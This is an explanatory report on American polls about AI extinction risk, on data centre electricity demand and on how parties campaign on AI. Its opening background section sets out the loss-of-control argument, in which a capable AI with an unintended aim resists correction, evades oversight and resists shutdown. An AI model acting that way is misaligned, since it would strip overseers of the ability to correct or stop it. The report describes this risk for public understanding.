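# Public opinion on AI extinction risk, and how parties campaign on AI and data centres

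## AI extinction risk, data centres and American elections: the background

AI extinction risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes the death of all or nearly all humans. Many people tell pollsters that this could happen, but few of them rank AI among the issues that decide their vote. Politicians on the left and right have campaigned on the more immediate issues of jobs, electricity bills, and the data centres that run AI systems. The evidence on how much fear of extinction has figured in those campaigns, if at all, comes mostly from polls and election results, which are easy to misread.

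### The risk, and why people disagree about it

The usual argument that AI could cause human extinction is about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task. Several companies are trying to build it. Their engineers train a system on data and then test what it does, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and no known method guarantees that it will pursue the aims they intended. Staying switched on and having more money and computing power help with almost any aim, so a very capable system with an unintended aim would have a reason to resist people who tried to correct it. If it were also better than them at planning and persuasion, they might fail to stop it, and human survival would then depend on an aim its developers did not intend.

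Researchers call the middle part of this argument "loss of control". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) covers it in a review of the evidence. More than 100 experts contributed to the review, which was mandated by the nations that attended an AI summit at Bletchley in England. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, AI systems could end up outside anyone's control if they became able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down. Experts disagree widely on how likely that is.

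The idea had circulated among researchers for years before it reached the general public on 30 May 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) that day quoted a preamble in which the organisers explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that they hoped to open up discussion. The statement gives no probability, date or policy,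 so people with very different estimates of the danger could sign it.

Those who doubt the risk mostly point out that humans are hard to wipe out. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, made this case in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American in 2025. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesised that people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for any AI to kill them all, then looked for a scenario that would refute this. Nuclear war did not, because some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species.

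The team found two other scenarios harder to rule out. A combination of engineered pathogens might kill nearly everyone, provided the AI could also reach isolated communities. A few hundred megatons of certain greenhouse gases, far stronger than carbon dioxide, would leave humans nowhere to live. The team concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. An AI would need to adopt extinction as its objective, gain control of the physical means, win human help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after the people who maintained it were gone. The first requirement is open to dispute because, under the argument from superintelligence, humans could die as a side effect of an AI pursuing some other aim.

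Specialists who estimate the danger mostly give low but not negligible probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey of AI experts and practised forecasters conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. The survey defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. Extinction within five years would count as a catastrophe, so a forecaster's probability of such sudden extinction can be no higher.

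Warnings from inside the industry have continued. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over the danger of self-improving superintelligence. The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) described his resignation as one of a series of increasingly dire statements by insiders. Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, reported that a colleague still at the company agreed with Coxon. The security experts in Hall's article thought the known AI incidents justified closer oversight but not panic.

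### Data centres and their electricity

A data centre is a building that houses computer servers, storage, network equipment, cooling and backup power. The most widely quoted figures on their electricity use come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. Its *Energy demand from AI* attributes about 60% of a modern centre's consumption to the servers. Cooling takes about 7% in very large, efficient centres and over 30% in some smaller company facilities.

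A watt is a rate of energy use, and a megawatt (MW) is a million watts. A traditional data centre draws 10 to 25 MW. A large AI centre can exceed 100 MW, which the IEA's *Artificial intelligence* equates with the consumption of 100,000 households, and the largest one under construction could use as much electricity as 2 million households. At that rate, one megawatt serves roughly 1,000 homes, but in the United States the number is closer to 700 or 800 because homes there use more electricity.

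Annual electricity use is measured in terawatt-hours (TWh). One terawatt-hour is a million megawatts of power used for one hour, and a 100 MW data centre running day and night for a year uses a little under 0.9 TWh. The world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published in April 2026. Their consumption had grown by 17% in a year, and consumption by centres built for AI had grown by 50%. The agency then projected that data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030. Its World Energy Outlook of November 2026 projected about 1,000 TWh, Kitson (2026) reported in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. This figure comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, which is based on policies governments have announced, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).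 Much of the growth will come from very large sites. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that 93 of them have a combined projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts (50,000 MW), an average of more than 500 MW each.

Data centres still use a small share of the world's electricity, about 1.5% in 2025 and a projected 3% or so in 2030. They matter politically because of where they are built. In the United States they account for almost half of the growth in electricity demand that the IEA expects up to 2030, and they cluster in particular counties, whereas demand from electric cars is spread across the whole grid. Residents can see a data centre, and a local or state body usually has to approve it. In April 2026 the IEA described data centres as a highly visible flashpoint for worries about energy prices and the environment, though it also found that they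 need not raise prices. Their effect on prices depends largely on how regulators divide the cost of new power stations and lines between data centres and other ratepayers, the households and businesses that pay electricity bills.

### How a poll works

Pollsters question a sample of people to estimate what a whole population thinks. For a probability sample, they draw at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as postal addresses or telephone numbers, so that each adult has a known chance of selection. The cheaper method is to use an opt-in online panel, whose members volunteered to answer surveys, usually for payment. Some firms combine the two by recruiting a panel at random and then questioning it online, so readers can tell little about a poll's quality just from knowing it was conducted online.

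Few samples match the population, so pollsters correct for this by weighting. If adults under 30 make up 20% of the population but only 10% of the sample, each of their answers counts double, and everyone else's counts for slightly less than one. Weighting corrects only for differences the pollster has measured. People who join survey panels may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education, which could bias polls about AI even after weighting.

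Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, ran a poll of this kind on 2 and 3 June 2023, days after the extinction statement. It analysed answers from 2,407 American adults in an opt-in panel. Its researchers modelled how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, then used the model to predict how the whole adult population would answer. As a check, they also weighted the sample by how often people used the internet, which barely changed the results. They could not correct for the small minority of American adults who are almost never online.

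The margin of error expresses how far a result may stray through the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample of 1,000 people it is

1.96 × √(0.25/1000) ≈ 0.031, or about 3 percentage points.

The 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5, the value for an evenly split question, where chance variation is greatest. The square root gives the typical size of a chance error, here 1.6 points. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a margin wide enough to include the true figure in 95 polls out of 100, so a result of 50% represents a range of about 47% to 53%. For a subgroup of 250 people, such as the young men in the sample, the margin doubles to about 6 points. A change between two separate polls of 1,000 people must exceed roughly 4 points before chance is an unlikely explanation.

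The margin of error covers only chance. Weighting usually widens the true margin, and for an opt-in panel the formula is only an approximation, because the panel's members were not chosen at random. The margin also leaves out question wording effects, which are differences in results caused by how the pollster phrased the question rather than by what people believe. In polls about AI extinction risk, wording can shift results by far more than 3 points.

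### Possible, likely, worrying, important

Pollsters ask about AI extinction risk in three ways that sound alike. They may ask whether AI could cause human extinction, and a person who puts the chance at one in a hundred can truthfully answer yes. They may ask how likely extinction is, preferably by a stated year. Or they may ask how concerned people are, which depends on their temperament and how near the danger feels, as well as how likely they think it is.

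The results of a single Rethink Priorities poll could support either an alarming headline or a reassuring one. An estimated 59% of American adults agreed with the 2023 statement that AI extinction risk should be a global priority, and 26% disagreed. When asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, people gave 26% on average, but half of the answers were 15% or lower, the most common was about 1%, and about 13% of adults would choose exactly zero. When asked how much they worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives, a broader matter than extinction, 68% chose "only a little bit" or less.

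Percentage answers call for particular caution. When the same organisation had offered a scale in words a few weeks earlier, 66% of adults called extinction from AI "not at all likely". Someone who thinks the chance is 1% might well pick that phrase, so the two results need not conflict, but they leave very different impressions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey three years later, members of the public estimated a 35% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. That is not much above the average estimate for human extinction in 2023. The dates, samples and methods differ, but the similar figures suggest that many people use percentages to express general unease rather than a calculated probability.

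Salience is the weight a voter gives an issue against other issues, which is different from the voter's opinion on it. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, and that 39% think it does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025. A person can hold both of these strong opinions and still choose a candidate based on the cost of housing. To measure salience, pollsters ask people to name the most important issue facing the country or to rank AI in a list with health care, prices and immigration.

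### American election terms

In a primary, voters choose a party's candidate for the general election. Where one party dominates a district, the primary often decides who wins the seat.

The midterms are the elections halfway through a president's four-year term. On 3 November 2026 voters elected the whole House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and most state governors.

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. It pays for its own advertising and gives no money to a candidate's campaign.

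A local ballot measure lets voters in a town or county decide a question directly, such as whether to impose a moratorium (a temporary ban) on building data centres.

### The cases by date

- **2023 to 2026:** YouGov, a polling company, repeats a question about AI ending the human race.
- **November 2025:** Georgia elects members of the commission that regulates its electricity companies.
- **2025 and 2026:** Senators Bernie Sanders, on the left, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, attack AI companies over jobs and data centres.
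- **2025 and 2026:** Republicans quarrel over data centres and over a federal override, a national law or order that would stop states from enforcing their own AI laws.
- **2026:** *The Argument*, an American magazine, polls voters on extinction and on the issues that matter most to them.
- **June 2026:** The AI industry spends money on a primary in New York.
- **September and October 2026:** Several polls on AI extinction risk produce very different figures.
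- **3 November 2026:** Ohio, South Carolina, Texas and Wisconsin vote in the midterms.
- **November 2026:** Forty-one local votes on data centres take place.
- **Up to late 2026:** Britain and Ireland face the same worries under other party systems.

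## YouGov's question on AI ending the human race, 2023 to 2026

On 3 April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were, if at all, about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". According to YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%. YouGov has since asked new samples the question at least eight times with hardly any change in wording, so the answers are easier to compare over time than those of different pollsters.

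The share of people very or somewhat concerned fell to 43% in November 2023, 39% the following March (YouGov, 2024) and a low of 36% at the end of 2024. The last of these surveys belongs in the series because YouGov asked about the same possibility and added up the same two answers. MarketingProfs, a trade publication, gives its dates and sample size. Concern then rose to 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June (YouGov, 2025), and to 45% the next spring (YouGov, 2026), almost the level of three years earlier.

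| Interviews | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 (retest) | 1,000 adult citizens | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| 14–18 March 2024 | 1,073 adult citizens | 39% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% |
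| September 2026 | – | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |

YouGov's margin of error for around 1,100 people is about 4 points after weighting, so a change between two such surveys needs to exceed about 5.5 points to be statistically significant. The fall from 46% to 36% and the recovery to 45% are both larger than that. The rise between March and June 2025 is only just large enough, and the smaller changes are weak evidence of a shift on their own.

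Concern may have started high partly because the subject was in the news, after more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing some AI systems. Even then, fewer than one person in five was very concerned, and the same was true in April 2026. The proportion who were not sure grew from 13% to 18% over the same period.

### The retest of April 2023

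Much of the criticism of the first result was about the questions that came before it. YouGov had first asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence, and then asked about a pause in a question that mentioned the fears expressed in the letter of "profound risks to society and humanity". Reading those words might have made people more likely to say they were concerned.

Within days YouGov ran a second poll, designed differently. It first asked how likely humanity was to end within various periods, from ten years to a million, and how concerned people were about that happening from any cause. It then asked how likely AI was to end humanity and let people answer that this was impossible. Only those who gave another answer were asked how concerned they were about it. YouGov dropped the question about AI overtaking human intelligence and moved the one about a pause later in the survey.

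The result barely changed, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, while 10% thought it impossible for AI to end the human race. YouGov evidently didn't need the lead-in about a pause to get a combined figure of 46%. But it had changed several things at once, and some of the changes could have cancelled out. For instance, opening with questions about the end of humanity could have raised concern by as much as removing the lead-in lowered it.

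In the retest, YouGov also asked about the end of the human race before naming any cause, and 43% of people were at least somewhat concerned. Once it named nuclear weapons as the cause, 66% were. The second figure should not be higher, because anyone who fears that nuclear weapons will end humanity should also fear that humanity will end. YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it. Naming a cause seems to bring it to mind and make it more worrying, which probably explains some of the concern about AI too.

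YouGov ran a cleaner test of the pause question's wording by randomly giving each person one of three versions. Support for a six-month pause was 57% with a bare question, 61% with the original wording, which included the technology leaders' fears, and 60% with a version that added their critics' arguments. The original wording had drawn 69% support in the first poll, held in the same month, so support varied more between the two polls than among the three versions.

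### AI among other threats

In the retest, AI ranked fifth among nine possible causes of extinction. Nuclear weapons and world war each concerned 66% of people, a pandemic 53%, climate change 52% and AI 46%. Fewer people were concerned about an act of God (42%), an asteroid impact (37%), a global inability to have children (31%) or an alien invasion (25%). When YouGov asked how likely each cause was to wipe out humanity, AI ranked seventh, with 44% considering it at least somewhat likely, compared with 62% for an act of God.

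A quarter of Americans said they were concerned about an alien invasion ending the human race, and one person in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes listed. Some of those who said they were concerned about AI may therefore be willing to express concern about almost anything a pollster lists.

Pollsters get much lower figures for AI when they make people choose among threats. In August 2025 YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. AI came fifth again, but only 16% picked it, while 55% picked nuclear war. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults recruited online for the single most likely cause. It estimated that 42% of Americans would choose nuclear war and 4% would choose AI, which came last of the five specific threats listed.

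Rethink Priorities designed that poll partly as a check on YouGov's. Because "concerned" can refer to probability as well as anxiety, it asked about the two separately. It estimated that 72% of adults worried little or not at all day to day about the negative effects of AI. If that estimate and YouGov's 46% are both right, at least 18% of adults were concerned about AI ending the human race but worried little about AI day to day, since the two figures add up to 118%. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) described a similar mismatch three years later, when 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely and 6% put AI among their top two issues.

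Including a time limit in the question also made a large difference. Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. YouGov's 44% came from a question with no time limit, so respondents could have been thinking of the very distant future. The answer scales differed too, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

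### Age and use of AI

Frequent users of AI tools were more worried than people who never used them. In the retest, 63% of those who used them somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of non-users. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, so frequent users were not simply more fearful in general. Similarly, in the late 2024 survey, concern reached 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI.

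Some of the difference in concern between AI users and non-users is probably a difference between generations, so it does not show that using AI makes people afraid of it. In the retest, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among those aged 65 and over. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) found that 41% of the older group never used AI tools, compared with 21% of the younger group.

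That age difference has since disappeared. In the spring 2026 wave, 43% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 44% of those aged 65 and over. These subgroups are small, with margins of error of 7 points or more, but the gap in 2023 was 30 points. The national total has stayed stable while concern has fallen among the young and risen among the old, and the political pattern has also changed.

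### Liberals and conservatives

In 2023, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending the human race. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and was 44% among conservatives.

Other polls help date the change, though their questions differ and they mostly compare parties. A YouGov poll of registered voters, covered in WIOD's *Poll* (2023), found Democrats and Republicans close together on whether AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. They were still close in mid-2025 on broader questions about AI. For example, a Pew Research Center survey quoted in *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) found that Democrats had caught up with Republicans, who had been the more concerned party in Pew's surveys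 since 2021. The parties first moved apart in early 2026, when YouGov asked 2,177 people about "a technology" ending the human race, without mentioning AI. The widest gap appears in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on interviews from 18 to 21 September.

| Date | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | AI is the likeliest cause of extinction | 3% | 6% |
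| August 2023 | AI could someday threaten human existence | 75% | 78% |
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% |
| August 2025 | AI's effects on society will be negative | 43% | 45% |
| August 2025 | AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | 12% | 18% |
| February–March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% |
| March–April 2026 | AI's effects on society will be negative | 51% | 41% |
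| March–April 2026 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 52% | 48% |
| September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |

The two questions about the most likely cause understate Democrats' fear of AI, because many Democrats use one of their choices on climate change. In August 2025, 56% of Democrats picked climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, which left Republicans with more choices for other threats.

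The partisan gap on YouGov's own question was 4 points in spring 2026. The survey included 362 Democrats and 309 Republicans, and with groups of that size a gap of less than about 10 points could be due to chance. The contrast with September is partly due to the switch from comparing parties to comparing ideological groups, since many Democrats do not call themselves liberal, and liberals and conservatives are further apart than Democrats and Republicans. The switch cannot explain the reversal since 2023, because YouGov compared liberals with conservatives both times. The gap most likely opened during 2026, much of it after the spring.

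A study from October 2025 fits this timing. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes how Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies how people reason, asked 403 Americans to rate their concern about 16 possible problems with AI, from deepfakes to job losses. The researchers averaged each person's ratings and used a regression to estimate the effect of each personal trait while holding the others constant. Political views had no significant effect, and Travis M. concluded that concern about AI had not yet been politicised. Being a woman and being spiritual had small effects, and all the traits together explained only 8% of the variation in concern.

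The regression is weaker evidence than it appears because it included three overlapping measures of conservatism (general, fiscal and social). A political effect gets split among such measures, so each can look insignificant even when politics matters. The researchers also checked each problem separately, which avoids that difficulty. More conservative participants were slightly less concerned about inequality and discrimination, and politics made no notable difference to concern about the other 14 problems.

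Superintelligence was the closest item on the list to extinction, which was not included. A 17-point gap between two groups of equal size corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17, slightly above the 0.15 that the researchers treated as worth reporting. If liberals and conservatives had differed over superintelligence in October 2025 as much as they differed over extinction a year later, the study would more likely than not have detected the gap, but it could easily have missed one half that size.

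### Why liberals became more worried

Party cues are an obvious possible explanation. People without a settled view on a subject often adopt the views of politicians they trust or reject those of politicians they dislike. Donald Trump has supported the AI industry since he returned to the presidency in January 2025, so if people are following party cues, his supporters should have become less worried about AI and his opponents more worried.

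Only the second half of that prediction came true. Conservatives were about as concerned in September 2026 as they had been in 2023. In the spring of 2026, 47% of Trump voters and 52% of Kamala Harris voters were concerned about AI ending the human race. The timing also fits the explanation poorly, since Democrats and Republicans still gave almost the same answers about AI's effects on society seven months into Trump's term. Trump's support for the industry may still have offset other influences that would have made conservatives more worried. These polls cannot test that, because they cannot show how conservatives would have answered in 2026 under a different president.

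Cues can also come from outside politics. Engagious (2026), a consultancy that tests political messages, told respondents that they should worry about catastrophic AI risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. If that holds generally, such warnings could persuade only one side even if everyone heard them. However, this is one firm's account of its own test. The split may also matter less for policy, because respondents supported all six policies that Engagious proposed, including an emergency "kill switch" for AI, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

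Liberals may instead have come to dislike AI for other reasons, which then changed their answers about extinction. Clearer Thinking found that people who worried about one problem with AI tended to worry about the rest, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation across its 16 items. Rethink Priorities had also found that day-to-day worry about AI correlated more strongly with expecting it to do more harm than good than with expecting it to cause extinction.

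Democrats had several such reasons by early 2026. In YouGov's survey on technology, 75% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans were concerned about its effect on the environment, and 70% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans about its effect on economic inequality. 29% of Democrats trusted the American government to use technology responsibly, compared with half of Republicans, and 47% trusted the military to do so, compared with 77% of Republicans. Democrats trusted schools and news organisations more than Republicans did, though.

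If this account is right, general opinion of AI should have divided along party lines before opinion on extinction did. The spring 2026 survey is consistent with this, with a partisan gap of 10 points on AI's effects on society and 4 points on AI ending the human race. But both gaps are small enough that the difference between them could be due to chance, so this is only weak evidence.

News events are a third possible explanation. *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, noted on 15 September that fears of AI wiping out humanity had surged over the previous week. It is unclear whether YouGov conducted its September survey before or after that surge. Concern had been growing for longer, however. YouGov's figure had recovered by June 2025, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain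 and Park, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Americans had become more worried about AI over several years, with young adults particularly concerned about jobs.

News can explain why concern rose, but not why it rose only among liberals, since conservatives heard the news too. The explanation that fits best is that a run of alarming news reached both groups, but liberals already distrusted the government and had other reasons to dislike AI, while conservatives were less inclined to believe the people giving the warnings. YouGov drew a new sample for each wave, so some of the change could also come from changes in who calls themselves liberal. Interviewing the same people repeatedly would show how many had changed their minds.

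By the end of September, other pollsters were reporting much higher totals than any in YouGov's series up to that spring, but they had asked different questions. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, reported a total of 73%.

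## The polls of September and October 2026, and why their figures differ

Five pollsters asked Americans about AI in September 2026, after a researcher's resignation set off a series of warnings from people inside the industry. Their headline figures differ mostly because they asked different questions.

### The September warnings

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September. He was 27 and had worked on training AI models there and at OpenAI, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). In a post on X, he accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

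Within a week Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published an essay urging the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. According to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed it. On 17 September PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026) covered OpenAI's announcement that it had found six new instances of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models. President Trump opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage. Poll respondents could therefore have heard warnings from the heads of AI companies and from a researcher who had quit, and heard the president dismiss them.

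### What each pollster asked

Public First, a London polling company, was the quickest, questioning 2,064 adults online for the news site Politico from 13 to 15 September. It asked how great a risk there was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called the risk "almost certain", 20% significant and 26% moderate, for the 63% total in the headlines. A further 15% thought the risk small and 7% saw none, according to Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state news agency, but its two figures add up to the 22% that Landymore gives for the same answers. The remaining 15% gave no answer.

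Headlines about the same answers could instead have reported that 78% of people saw some risk, or that 37% saw at least a significant risk. The 63% figure includes people who chose "moderate", the middle of the five answers, which people without a firm view tend to pick. Respondents may also disagree about what "moderate" means. One person might use it for a 5% chance of human extinction, and another only for a 40% chance.

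CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Harm covers far more than extinction. Someone who doesn't believe in superintelligence could still worry that an AI would break into a hospital's computers and delay treatment.

In a poll for The Economist from 18 to 21 September, YouGov asked how serious the risks of AI are. It reports that 45% of Independents called them very serious, a share between those of Democrats and Republicans. These risks could include fraud and unemployment, so the figures don't measure how many people expect extinction. YouGov uses its opt-in panel for this series, and a July wave had 1,559 adult citizens (YouGov, 2026).

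The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, using a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. People can say "too fast" for many reasons. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver the reporters interviewed, put job losses first, including his own, but also mentioned the killer robots in *Terminator*.

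Quinnipiac University's poll, released on 30 September, came closest to asking how concerned people are about extinction. It found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all.

In October 2025, well before Coxon resigned, 53% of Americans already told Yahoo and YouGov they thought AI was likely to destroy humanity.

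| Poll | Date | What people judged | Result | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% likely | – |
| Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% moderate or greater | 15% |
| CBS News | 18 September 2026 (publication) | Whether they worry that AI will act on its own to harm people | Most worried | – |
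| Economist/YouGov | 18–21 September 2026 | How serious the risks of AI are | Very serious: 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents, 29% of Republicans | – |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026 | Whether AI is developing too fast | 64% too fast | 1% |
| Quinnipiac | 30 September 2026 (release) | How concerned they are that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned | 2% |

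The published margins of error are a poor guide to which poll is most reliable. Politico reports a margin of 2.2 points for 2,064 people, and AP-NORC reports 2.9 points for 2,140. The formula for a simple random sample gives 2.2 points for Politico's poll and 2.1 for AP-NORC's. AP-NORC's margin therefore seems to include the extra uncertainty that weighting usually adds, while Politico's seems to leave it out. Politico's poll may well be the less precise of the two.

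### How the wording moves the figure

Quinnipiac asked about concern that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, which people could feel even if they thought AI almost certainly wouldn't cause human extinction. YouGov's long-running question describes a more definite event, and in September 2026 even the figure for liberals, 61%, was below Quinnipiac's figure for all adults.

YouGov got figures close to Quinnipiac's when it used similar wording. In August 2023, three years before the September warnings, at least three-quarters of voters in each party told YouGov that AI could someday threaten human existence. This is the best reason to think that Quinnipiac's 73% is due more to the phrase "could potentially threaten" than to a sudden change in opinion.

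Whether a poll asks about concern or likelihood has a less predictable effect. It barely mattered in YouGov's retest of April 2023, where the figures were 46% and 44%. Yet two polls that both asked about likelihood, seven months apart, found 53% (Yahoo and YouGov) and 27% (*The Argument*). The phrase "destroy humanity" may explain part of this gap, since it could describe a ruined civilisation with survivors, while "extinct" could not. The samples and answer scales could also matter, and nobody has tested the two versions on random halves of one sample.

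Pollsters also differ in how they handle "don't know" answers. An online questionnaire usually has to show "not sure" as an option, and 18% picked it when YouGov asked its extinction question in spring 2026. A telephone interviewer can read out only the substantive answers and record "don't know" when someone volunteers it. Quinnipiac polls by telephone. For its previous AI poll, in March 2026, it reached 1,397 adults by dialling random numbers, according to EMARKETER's *US Consumers Are Generally Concerned and Not Very Excited About AI* (2026). In Quinnipiac's September poll, only 2% gave no answer to the question about survival.

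Leaving out the people who gave no opinion raises YouGov's spring figure from 45% to 55% (45 ÷ 82) and Quinnipiac's from 73% to 74% (73 ÷ 98), which narrows the gap between them from 28 points to about 20. This is a rough estimate because it assumes that the undecided would have split as everyone else did, and people with no opinion on AI may also be less worried about it. The same calculation raises Politico's figure from 63% to 74% (63 ÷ 85), level with Quinnipiac's. The match is partly luck, since Politico asked respondents to judge the size of a risk and Quinnipiac asked about their own concern.

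The effect of recent news is harder to isolate, because few pollsters had asked the same question shortly before September. Quinnipiac asked a broader question in both March and September, about whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In March, 55% of Americans expected more harm, up 11 points from the previous April, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, 53% did. The warnings had not made people gloomier about AI in their own lives, although they may still have raised fear of extinction. There is some evidence in YouGov's series that they did among liberals, but the effect of September's news can't be separated from that of earlier events over the summer.

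Earlier questions in the same survey can also affect an answer, as YouGov's critics argued in 2023. Fox News tells readers of its own AI poll that "question wording and order can influence results". Quinnipiac's survey also covered rogue AI agents, guardrails and the trustworthiness of company leaders. If interviewers asked about those topics first, respondents might well have expressed more concern about human survival.

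### Which comparisons are fair

The successive figures from Yahoo (53%), Politico (63%) and Quinnipiac (73%) are not evidence of rising fear, because the pollsters asked different questions. Yahoo asked about the likelihood of an event, Politico about the size of a risk, and Quinnipiac about concern. Politico and Quinnipiac also released their results only two weeks apart. The similarity between Politico's 63% and AP-NORC's 64% is a coincidence, because AP-NORC's figure measures support for slower AI development, which people can want without fearing extinction.

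The safest comparison is between two results for the same question from the same pollster. Quinnipiac's 55% and 53% can be compared this way, as can the results in YouGov's series on the end of the human race. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that most surveys on AI provide only a snapshot. It names two other recurring YouGov surveys, on automation and on robots surpassing human intelligence, among the few that track opinion over time.

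Comparing groups within one poll is also fair, because all respondents were asked the same questions. In Politico's poll, 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. The two groups were equally likely to call the destruction of humanity almost certain. Democrats and Republicans differed more on the pace of development. About three-quarters of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

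That contrast comes from two polls, and the exact sizes of the gaps are not comparable because one poll grouped people by vote and the other by party. But the contrast fits YouGov's spring survey, in which Democrats and Republicans differed more over AI's effects on society than over extinction. Politicians who campaign on the speed of AI development may therefore find a more partisan audience than those who talk about human survival, although fear of extinction has also become more partisan.

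Differences by age depend on the question. AP-NORC found that people under 30 were more concerned about the speed of AI than those aged 60 or over, but in the spring YouGov had found the young and old equally worried about AI ending the human race. Younger people may worry more about the pace because they have more of their working lives ahead of them, but the polls do not test that.

### Misuse and autonomous AI

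Quinnipiac also asked people which worried them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. More people chose humans using AI (52%) than autonomous agents (33%). Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity, and 12% had no opinion.

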